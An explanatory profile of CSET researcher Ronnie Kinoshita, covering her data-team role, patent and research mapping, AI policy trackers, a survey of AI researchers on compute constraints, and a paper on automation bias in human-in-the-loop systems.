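# Ronnie Kinoshita, deputy director of data science and research at CSET

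## Who is Ronnie Kinoshita, and what does the job at CSET involve?

Ronnie Kinoshita is an American policy researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, where she is deputy director of data science and research. Kinoshita trained in psychology, ran the centre's surveys, and now helps lead the team that builds its datasets and research tools. Her best-documented work includes a survey that asked AI researchers how far computing power limits them, a paper on people's tendency to trust automated systems too much, and a count of the people who build AI in the United States. She wrote nearly all of it with colleagues.

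### The centre and its data team

CSET was founded in 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially AI, affect security, and brief officials and legislators on their findings. In its annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) named two donors of a million dollars or more: Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations. Apple gave less than $100,000 and the chip maker NVIDIA less than $15,000. These two gifts are small, but they matter to readers of research on AI chips and the AI industry. CSET says it takes money from parties who respect its intellectual independence.

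CSET has more than 60 staff, 14 of them in data science and engineering, according to its slides *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024). The team includes data scientists, software engineers, and survey and translation specialists. According to CSET's *Data* page, they maintain more than 60 datasets, which they clean, link and classify so that other researchers can use them. They also run the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public site with ten tools and eight open datasets. ETO's flagship is the Map of Science, which groups more than 200 million academic articles into clusters based on how they cite one another.

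Most of CSET's other researchers work in subject teams, on topics such as biotechnology, cybersecurity, the workforce and China's technology programmes. They often need data that they could not assemble alone. CSET describes the deputy director's first duty as matching the data team's projects to these researchers' needs and to the centre's strategy. Kinoshita also works to improve the quality of data-driven research across the organisation, and mentors colleagues on research design, quantitative and qualitative analysis, and "data storytelling", which means presenting numbers so that a non-specialist can follow the argument.

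### Training and posts

Kinoshita has a B.A. in psychology and chemistry from Hendrix College and an M.S. in industrial-organizational psychology from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. That field studies how employers select, train and assess staff, and how to measure things like skill or motivation reliably. Much of this measurement relies on questionnaires, which fits Kinoshita's first known post at CSET, as survey specialist. She designed and led all of the centre's surveys and other research on human subjects. Neither CSET's biography nor the one in AIhub's 2024 interview with Kinoshita and the data scientist Rebecca Gelles, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, lists a job before CSET.

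Like Kinoshita, Catherine Aiken, the director of data science and research, held the survey post before managing the data team, according to CSET's *Catherine Aiken* staff page. Aiken's publications include surveys of recent AI PhDs about their careers and immigration plans, and a survey of AI professionals about working on Department of Defense projects. Kelly Beavan, who came from doctoral work at the University of Maryland, now has the survey job, according to CSET's *Kelly Beavan* staff page.

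The exact date of Kinoshita's promotion is unclear, but she was deputy director by 10 April 2024, when AIhub introduced her in that role and gave her earlier title as "Survey Research Analyst". An archived team page from January 2022 already shows Aiken as director and does not show Kinoshita, but CSET displayed only fourteen people there, so her absence proves little.

### Mapping research and patents

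Several of Kinoshita's projects deal with records of science and invention that are too large for anyone to read in full and are not already sorted into the categories policymakers care about.

The earliest of these projects concerns dangerous pathogens. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one, such as spreading between hosts. Loss-of-function research weakens or removes an ability. Both have helped scientists to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but some studies involve highly virulent pathogens that could spread widely among people after an accident or a deliberate release. In August 2023 Caroline Schuerger, Steph Batalis, Katherine Quinn, Kinoshita, Owen Daniels and Anna Puglisi mapped this research worldwide for CSET. They combined machine learning, which can search millions of papers, with review by subject experts, who can judge whether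 an experiment changed what an organism is able to do. Quinn, a data scientist, worked with Puglisi, who had led CSET's biotechnology programmes, in the kind of collaboration that Kinoshita now oversees.

The patent clusters apply similar methods to inventions. Patents are awkward material. They come in many languages, the prose is dense and legal, and inventors have reason to word an application strategically so that competitors cannot get round it. CSET began with 130 million patents. An inventor often files for the same invention in several countries, so the team first merged the documents into 70 million "families", each standing for one invention. It then measured how closely the families relate to one another, using three kinds of evidence:

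- citations from one patent to another;
- the wording of titles and abstracts;
- the wording of the classification codes that patent offices assign.

A multilingual language model converted each passage from the two kinds of text into a vector, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with other lists to estimate how similar two passages are. The citations and similarities form a network, which a clustering algorithm divided into 116,370 groups averaging about 600 patent families each. Combining these kinds of evidence is sensible because inventors choose the wording of their abstracts, while the patent office assigns the codes.

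CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Patent Clusters*, one instalment of the series, shows where AI patents appear among these groups. At least one appears in 30,841 clusters, or 26.5 percent. The share of AI patents in each cluster is more informative, because a single AI patent among thousands is enough for a cluster to count. That share is at most 5 percent in a cluster on editing the genes of soybeans and other crops, between 10 and 25 percent for detecting falls by elderly or frail people and similar safety systems, between 50 and 75 percent for analysing lung images, and above 75 percent for neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons. CSET says a low share could mean that AI has only begun to reach the field, or that it is one of several ways to do the job. Figures from one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, but repeating the count some years later could, since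 the share should rise steadily only if the first is true.

Kinoshita's staff page lists one part of this three-part series. It must be the first or the third, because Quinn, Batalis and Gelles wrote the second, CSET's *The NIH's Impact on Research and Innovation*, which traces publicly funded biomedical research into later patents. The clusters have since become a public tool, the Map of Patents, which ETO introduced in *Chart the innovation landscape*. The map covers 107 patent authorities, and users can look up a cluster's main owners and inventors, its recent growth and its patent grant rate.

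Work of this kind depends on open records. In March 2025, the data team and the Open Research Community Accelerator (ORCA) held a workshop on how to improve them, with support from the National Science Foundation. More than 30 experts discussed open science (making papers, data and code freely available), metascience (the study of how research works), and how AI could help with both. That June, Aiken, Greg Tananbaum, James Dunham, Kinoshita and Erin McKiernan published a report with high-priority recommendations for policymakers, funders and researchers, based on the panels and discussions. The recommendations are informed opinion, as the workshop did not test whether any of the proposed uses of AI would make research better or faster.

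Project Atlas, which CSET started in early 2026 with money from Google.org and ORCA as a partner, involves many of the same concerns. CSET's *Project Atlas* page divides the work into three tracks: extracting better data from publications, building prototypes for particular uses, and sharing the results. The team plans to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to pull details from papers, summarise groups of papers and patents, and predict which areas will grow.

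In September 2026 Aiken and Kinoshita published *Creating ATLAS*, a CSET report on a roundtable about one part of this plan. They had asked experts how to connect publications with patents in new ways, and how to describe the connections in pictures or ordinary language. Analysts can already make some connections using the patent clusters. Patents can cite research papers, so an analyst can collect the papers that a cluster cites and find them on the Map of Science to see which areas of research feed a technology. Other links are being sought because a citation indicates that a paper contributed to an invention but not how much, and because citations miss research that influenced an inventor but wasn't cited.

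### Tracking federal AI policy

Kinoshita has also worked on two trackers that turn long government documents into lists of tasks. The first covers President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, and the second covers the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Analysts pick out each passage that calls for specific government work and record the task, the agency responsible and the timing.

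For example, one clause of the 2023 order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 270 days to establish guidelines for developing and deploying safe and trustworthy AI systems. The details to extract are the agency (Commerce), the deliverable (the guidelines) and the deadline (late July 2024). The order contained many such clauses, with different agencies and deadlines, so a reader who wanted to know whether the government was on schedule needed them in one place. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the first tracker is now mainly of historical use.

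Kinoshita and Mia Hoffmann, a CSET researcher, published the second on 5 November 2025. Its title, *The Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, is the name of the January 2025 order that called for the Action Plan, but the tracker breaks down the plan itself. It shows which agencies are responsible for carrying out the plan's recommendations and what types of action the recommendations involve.

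Kinoshita's comments to the American broadcaster NPR in April 2026 were also about the difference between an instruction and a recommendation. Mathur and Sharma (2026), in *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, reported on local opposition to the large computing sites that AI needs, and on the federal response. In March, President Trump had announced a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", which called on AI companies to supply or pay for all the energy their data centers use. That month he had also released a "National AI Legislative Framework" suggesting how Congress should write this into law.

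"The enforcement mechanisms are so weak," Kinoshita told them. She said the plan was "not regulation" and "not an executive order" but "a nonbinding list of recommendations to Congress" with "no directives for the executive branch". That description fits the legislative framework better than the pledge. Mathur and Sharma also paraphrased her as saying that the administration's interest showed the data center debate had grown from a local issue into a national one, and that it would be relevant to the year's midterm elections. In the article, Kinoshita criticized the plan's lack of legal force but did not say whether the country should build more data centers or fewer.

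### Names and publications

Readers searching for Kinoshita's work need three forms of the name. CSET's publications use "Ronnie Kinoshita", the biography on its website opens with "Ronnie-Jade Kinoshita", and the paper on computing power at the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, has "Veronica Kinoshita". AIhub's interview confirms that Veronica and Ronnie are the same person, since it lists Veronica among the paper's authors and introduces Kinoshita as Ronnie.

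Kinoshita returned to AAAI in March 2025, when she, Sonali Subbu Rathinam, Adrian Thinnyun and Mina Narayanan presented research at one of its workshops. CSET's annual report mentions this without giving a title, so it is unclear which project or projects they presented.

The most recent major study, *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), counts that workforce using job advertisements and employee profiles. The table lists it with the other publications whose date and authors are known.

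| Date | Publication | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | *"The Main Resource is the Human"*, a survey of AI researchers | Micah Musser, Rebecca Gelles, Catherine Aiken, Andrew Lohn |
| August 2023 | Map of gain- and loss-of-function research | Caroline Schuerger, Steph Batalis, Katherine Quinn, Owen Daniels, Anna Puglisi |
| 2024 | *Resource Democratization*, the AAAI paper (as Veronica Kinoshita) | Rebecca Gelles, Micah Musser, James Dunham |
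| November 2024 | *AI Safety and Automation Bias* | Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco |
| June 2025 | *Opportunities in Open Science, Metascience, and Artificial Intelligence* | Catherine Aiken, Greg Tananbaum, James Dunham, Erin McKiernan |
| November 2025 | Tracker of the AI Action Plan | Mia Hoffmann |
| June 2026 | *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* | Sonali Subbu Rathinam |
| September 2026 | *Creating ATLAS* | Catherine Aiken |

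Kinoshita's staff page also lists the tracker of the 2023 order, the patent-cluster instalment, three short pieces on CSET's surveys, and a report on apprenticeships in North Carolina's life sciences industry.

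## What did the survey of AI researchers find about computing power?

In 2022, American policymakers saw computing power, or compute, as a promising way to steer AI. That October, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A federal task force was also planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed $2.25 billion shared facility that would give researchers compute, data and technical help. Supporters hoped it would speed up research and make it fairer, since few universities could match the hardware of large companies.

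They had some evidence. According to *AI and Compute*, an earlier CSET report, the compute demands of top models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, compared with every two years before that. But such figures describe a small group of famous systems. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, the CSET analyst Micah Musser noted that about 75 percent of the newest models in the main database were language models, which most AI researchers do not work on. CSET therefore decided to ask researchers what held them back.

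The survey produced two papers. *"The Main Resource is the Human"* is an April 2023 policy brief with Musser as lead author. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), presented the results to AI researchers at the AAAI conference. Both papers use the same survey responses, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

CSET had previewed the project, a collaboration with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in a "data snapshot", one of a series of short posts about its surveys. Another snapshot covered a 2019 survey of 254 people with AI-related PhDs from leading American universities. Of those who answered one question, 77 percent ranked a strong university and research ecosystem first or second among five things a country needs to build AI talent. These posts are probably among the three short survey pieces on Kinoshita's staff page.

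### How the survey worked

The team began with people who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It found email addresses for 27,172 of them who had an American affiliation. Academics dominate these venues, so the team used LinkedIn to add industry researchers, who were either technical staff at 46 AI startups or people with job titles such as machine learning engineer. It drew about 5,000 of these LinkedIn profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894.

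Kinoshita and her colleagues then tested draft questions in interviews with AI researchers to check that people understood them as intended. They sent out three pilot versions in late spring 2022 and the main survey in June. The main survey had 30 to 35 multiple-choice questions and one open question, and took a median of eight minutes. A screening question excluded anyone who did not build, develop, study or maintain AI systems at least some of the time.

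The team received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of the 410, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government. The team left out of its analysis another 47 people who answered after receiving the survey through professional networks. CSET's survey repository shows that including them would not have changed the core results.

The two lists contain at most 31,066 people, so about 1.7 percent responded. The true rate among people who saw the invitation must be higher, because some addresses were dead, but even if half were, more than 96 percent of the people reached did not reply. At a CSET event in May 2023, Musser cited the dead addresses in defence of the low rate and added that the number of responses matters much more than the rate. That is only partly right, because a large number of responses reduces random error but does not correct for differences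 between the people who reply and those who don't. With 533 answers, chance alone would move a percentage by about four points either way, which is small compared with most of the gaps in the results.

It is hard to guess which way this would push the results. Researchers short of compute might be more eager to answer a survey about it, but so might researchers tired of hearing that compute is everything. The team collected little personal information, for privacy reasons, so it could not check thoroughly. It looked at university email domains, which were split fairly evenly among institutions ranked in the world's top 50, those ranked 51 to 200, and those ranked lower. However, this check counted domains instead of people and included researchers who were invited but never replied. It therefore shows that the invitations went to many kinds of university, but not that the answers came from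 them.

### What held projects back

Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about two of their projects from the previous five years, the most significant one and the one that had needed the most compute. For 67 percent, these were the same project. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, compared with 52 percent for "large amounts of compute" and 51 percent for "unique data".

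The wording probably widens this gap, because almost all research needs specialised knowledge to succeed but plenty of it doesn't need *large amounts* of compute. A factor can also be essential without being scarce. The next question, about what respondents would spend the extra money on first if their current project's budget doubled, comes closer to measuring scarcity. About 52 percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

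In the two years before the survey, respondents had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or available researchers. They had revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.773), and more often for lack of data than for either.

In all, 76 percent had revised projects at least "sometimes" because they lacked compute, but 43 percent had never rejected one for that reason. Scarce compute seems to change how people carry out a project more often than whether they attempt it. They might, for instance, train a smaller model or run fewer experiments. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for "limited experiments" when the authors had too little compute to run more.

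### Universities and companies

In the most surprising result, academics reported spending significantly less money than industry researchers on compute for their most demanding project, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that trains most AI systems, running for one hour.

They gave several reasons to trust the figures for hours more than those for cost. More people could answer in hours (332) than in dollars (261). Academics more often use machines on their own premises, which the university has already paid for, and often get discounts from cloud companies. But an hour on an old, cheap GPU counts the same as an hour on the best one, and they concede that academics may have worse chips. People who reported equal hours could therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

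"Industry" is also a broad category. Of the 120 industry respondents, 84 worked for companies with more than 500 employees, but very few companies of that size train the largest models. In his talk, Musser distinguished a divide between universities and industry as a whole from one between a few very rich companies and everyone else. The survey is evidence against the first divide but provides little evidence about the second.

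Academics reported more often than industry researchers that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a shortage would limit their contributions over the next decade. According to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the CSET brief by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 70 percent of academics named better pay as an important reason to move to industry, while 35 percent named better computing resources.

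### Why so little concern?

Gelles and Kinoshita had expected researchers to put compute first. In their interview with AIhub, they explained that academics with little compute "have already figured out how to work without it" and had settled into subfields and projects that need less. One respondent described the same choice in answer to the survey's open question, writing that they would have loved more compute but were "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

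The researchers who already used the most compute were the most concerned about future compute, and the academics among them were the most worried. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans because they lacked compute.

But if the explanation is right, it weakens the broader claim that compute isn't the "binding constraint" in the paper's title. A constraint binds if loosening it would change what people do. Someone who gave up on large models years ago, and now studies efficient small ones, may never reject a project for lack of compute, because they no longer consider projects that need more than they have. Others may have left for industry and so dropped out of the academic sample. Gelles and Kinoshita accepted part of this point in the interview, saying that more compute might still help the next set of researchers or open up problems that nobody can solve now. The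 survey is a good measure of how constrained people felt in the careers they had already chosen.

Because of this adaptation, if a government offers free compute to everyone, the researchers who already have plenty may be the most eager to take it. CSET therefore warned in its summary of the brief that well-meant attempts to democratise research could widen existing inequalities in compute use. This is a reasonable worry, though the survey did not test what light users would do if they were offered more compute.

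Respondents answered the survey months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and described projects going back to about 2017. Many researchers who did not need a large language model then may need one now, if only to compare it with their own method.

A further difficulty is that a survey weights all respondents equally. Someone building a robot arm counts as much as someone training the most capable model in the world, even if the second project affects far more people. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute was limiting progress towards more general models, but said this affected "a small minority of AI researchers". Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, who moderated the 2023 event, pressed Musser on this point, arguing that language models might be a minority interest and still be the most important part of AI. Musser replied that governments usually fund basic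 science broadly, without deciding in advance which branch will prove useful, and questioned whether language models were as strategically valuable as people assumed. His first point is still a good argument about how to fund universities, but his second has aged badly, since the most capable AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models.

### Compute, algorithms and the next decade

Respondents also judged what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table gives the share who strongly agreed that each factor mattered.

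| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. "More researchers" came last for the next decade, behind compute, so the table is not clearly further evidence for the importance of talent. Respondents expected better ideas to matter more, and that may depend more on having very good researchers than on having many.

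It was reasonable to expect compute to matter less. Musser calculated that if the old trend had continued, training a single model could have cost as much as the US economy produces in a year by as early as 2026, so the trend could not last. The brief also offered a less flattering explanation, which Gilbert + Tobin quote, that researchers tend to find progress through brute force less interesting than progress that needs their own creativity, and may underrate it.

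Later evidence mostly supports the forecast about algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F the amount of compute used to train it, k the gain from extra compute, and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models, because models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

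Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, and on these central figures better methods produced slightly more than half of that gain. The estimate is rough, since the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the family. Also, b includes both better training data and better algorithms, which the CSET survey listed separately.

Better algorithms themselves depend on compute, however, because researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, an essay on one of the leading AI companies, sets out this relationship with a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

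(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labour alone would make progress about 46 percent faster, and doubling the compute alone about 37 percent faster. Doubling both would double the rate of progress. The exponents are assumptions, but each input makes the other more useful in this model, so "talent or compute?" is a poor question for a leading lab. AI can also provide labour in the model, so a company can now use compute to supply some of its talent. The 2022 questionnaire treated hiring people and buying compute as separate ways to spend a budget, which was sensible at the time.

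The respondents were therefore right to expect more from algorithms, but their forecast is much weaker evidence that compute would become less valuable.

### Compute at universities, and the NAIRR in 2026

Newer figures suggest that academic shortages are more serious than the CSET survey indicated. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running nonstop for a year supply about 35,000 GPU-hours. The two highest answer bands in the CSET survey covered 50,001 GPU-hours and up, so a typical academic in 2024 could not have reached them within a year.

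There is some support, though, for CSET's result on the gap between universities and companies. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and surveyed 229 first authors. More compute went with more citations and more national funding, but they found no strong correlation between compute and whether the work came from academia or industry. They looked only at published papers, so they would have missed projects that never started for lack of hardware. Compute also may not explain the additional citations, since a well-funded group can afford better staff as well as more chips.

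Asked in the CSET survey what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Many wanted money they could spend as they saw fit. Some doubted that government machines would stay up to date, and others worried about the time and technical help needed to move their work onto them. Musser instead took the results as a case for education and more visas for skilled immigrants. An audience member at his talk objected that talent policy is slow, whereas export controls on chips work almost at once. Musser answered that compute was too convenient politically. When he suggested immigration to people involved in policymaking, some told him they couldn't say that to their boss.

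The government went ahead with shared compute, opening a NAIRR pilot in 2024. CSET estimated that the pilot's first six resources had the capacity of roughly 5,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip at the time. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). That month the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The award for the centre is $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. It pays for a single national portal, training, user support and a forum for feedback, which addresses some of the respondents' complaints about technical help.

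In August the NSF had also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs to widen access to compute and data. These efforts may still not meet demand. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* concluded that both the number of researchers who rely on such systems and the cost of the hardware are rising faster than public investment.

It is unclear whether the new resources reach researchers who have little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that people at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71 percent of users on earlier national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A similar breakdown for the NAIRR that also showed how much compute users had before they joined would be the first direct test of CSET's warning that shared compute may go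 mainly to those who already have it.

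## Why does the paper on automation bias say that a human in the loop is not enough?

Kinoshita's next major paper after the compute survey was about the people who use AI and are supposed to catch its mistakes. Governments and companies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what an automated system does, or can stop it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argued that this person cannot prevent every accident, partly because people tend to rely too much on automated systems, even when other evidence contradicts them.

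This tendency, automation bias, produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the system. Automation bias can also occur with software that isn't AI. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters after faulty accounting software showed money missing from post offices. Its managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

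How much a human in the loop reduces errors depends on how many the person catches. Suppose a hypothetical system handles 100,000 cases and gets 1 percent of them wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. If the operator catches nine errors in ten, 100 remain, or 0.1 percent of all cases. If the operator catches three in ten, 700 remain, or 0.7 percent. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, since a person approves every case.

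Improving the system may not help either. Suppose engineers halve its error rate to 0.5 percent, and the careful operator, who now rarely sees a mistake, relaxes and catches only three in ten. Then 0.35 percent of cases end in an uncorrected error, which is more than before. Some evidence suggests that people do relax this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

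Kahn and colleagues traced the bias to three levels:

- the user, whose knowledge, experience and confidence affect how far they trust the system;
- the technical design, including the controls and the way the system presents information;
- the organisation, through its training, procedures and policies.

The paper illustrates each level with a case study. Time pressure, workload and stress can also strengthen or weaken the bias, but the paper mostly leaves them aside. Its attention to training and workplace rules fits Kinoshita's background in industrial-organizational psychology, though it does not identify who wrote which part.

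### Tesla and its drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla's marketing suggests something closer to a car that drives itself. Drivers learn about the system mostly by using it. A new version can arrive as a software update with written notes but no test, and after many trips without trouble, watching the road may start to seem unnecessary. Even Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote of getting "so comfortable under Autopilot" on a test drive that he missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls. The drive took place in the weeks before Autopilot's first fatal US crash, in 2016.

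The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later reviewed 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged the automatic steering. At least 13 fatal crashes involved misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

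The 211 collisions are the clearest sign of over-reliance, while the 111 accidental disengagements look more like confusion about whether the system was on. Kahn and colleagues used Tesla as their example of bias at the user level, but NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. Autopilot was easy to switch on and took a lot of control, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on their attention were weak. The regulator described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

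In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them another software update. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned on the steering feature, and could suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the regulator opened a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) reported in May that investigators could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the recall.

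By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99 percent, but it measures installation, not whether drivers pay more attention. The 20 crashes don't show this either without a figure for the distance those cars had driven. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In March 2026 it moved a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to a stage that typically comes before a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

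### Airbus, Boeing and their pilots

Kahn and colleagues used airline pilots to examine the role of design. Pilots train for years and know their aircraft well, so ignorance is a less likely explanation when they misjudge an automated system.

Airbus uses "hard" limits, meaning the computer blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. This protects passengers from a pilot's mistake. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit in case the computer is wrong. Kahn and colleagues judged neither approach better, and said both work when the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots.

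Boeing did neither with the 737 Max. It added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had not properly told them about it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. MCAS departed from one of Boeing's design principles, which was to build on pilots' past training and experience.

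Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew then put the plane into a stall. The computer announced the stall, but the crew did not recognise it because there were so many other alerts. Some analysts also blamed automation for making stalls so rare over time that pilots had little practice in dealing with them, which they needed when the computer handed back control.

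### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track incoming aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. They have nearly the same operating modes. In the most manual mode, the user decides whether a radar track is friendly or hostile. In others, the system identifies tracks itself or picks out threats for a person to engage. In the most automatic mode, the system fires without approval, though a person can stop it.

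The Army favored automation, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Critics said its training relied too much on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews reason to trust it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. A government review blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including operating rules and displays that did not suit the mission.

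In some of these incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. This is the paper's best evidence that a human in the loop is not enough, because the operator's confirmation was meant to prevent such an attack and didn't.

The Navy tended to rely on people. Several sailors take part in identifying a track, even when AEGIS could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity might be faulty. Yet on 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending.

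The manual in this comparison dates from three years after the disaster, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy had trained the Vincennes crew. Under the manual, sailors were also to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come, so distrust of the equipment did not necessarily make them slower to fire.

### The recommendations

Kahn and colleagues made three recommendations, each matching a case study. First, they called for qualification standards to ensure that users understand what a system can and cannot do. Tesla drivers did not have to pass a test when an update changed their car. Second, manufacturers should keep to a consistent design philosophy and explain any departure to existing users, which Boeing failed to do with MCAS. Third, organisations should regularly review their policies as the technology and its uses change. For example,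 a default suited to ballistic missiles should be reviewed before a unit uses it in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

These precautions are sensible, but the paper tests none of them. The Tesla recall is the closest thing to a test, and it changed alerts and controls without adding a qualification standard.

### How well the cases support the argument

The paper's main cases all ended badly, which is why investigators wrote the reports it uses. When an operator notices a mistake and cancels a launch, there may be no report. Kahn and colleagues did not compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, or accident rates for Airbus and Boeing, and they acknowledged that automation has made flying safer overall. The cases show that human approval can fail, even among trained people with every reason to be careful, but not how often it fails or which remedy would help most.

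Some of the cases are also not clearly automation bias. The 737 Max pilots could hardly over-rely on software that nobody had properly told them about. Instead, Boeing relied too much on the pilots, treating them as a safeguard without making sure that they could act as one. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard ratings. This case fits the paper's subtitle, *The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*, better than its title.

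Iran Air 655 involved the opposite mistake, as the authors say, because the ship's crew disregarded a system that was right. Researchers call a tendency to do this algorithm aversion, though the paper also cites studies that attribute the mistake to the AEGIS display and the crew's expectation of an attack. Teaching operators to be more suspicious might have prevented the Patriot deaths, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655. Operators need to trust the system about as much as it deserves, which is much harder to teach than suspicion.

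### Experiments with aircraft

Experiments can supply some of the missing rates, because researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how many people follow it. The paper's discussion of users cites one that Kahn had run with Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

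When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in the subject had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance was 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. If a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, a short course could make them more so, which is a reason to set any qualification standard fairly high.

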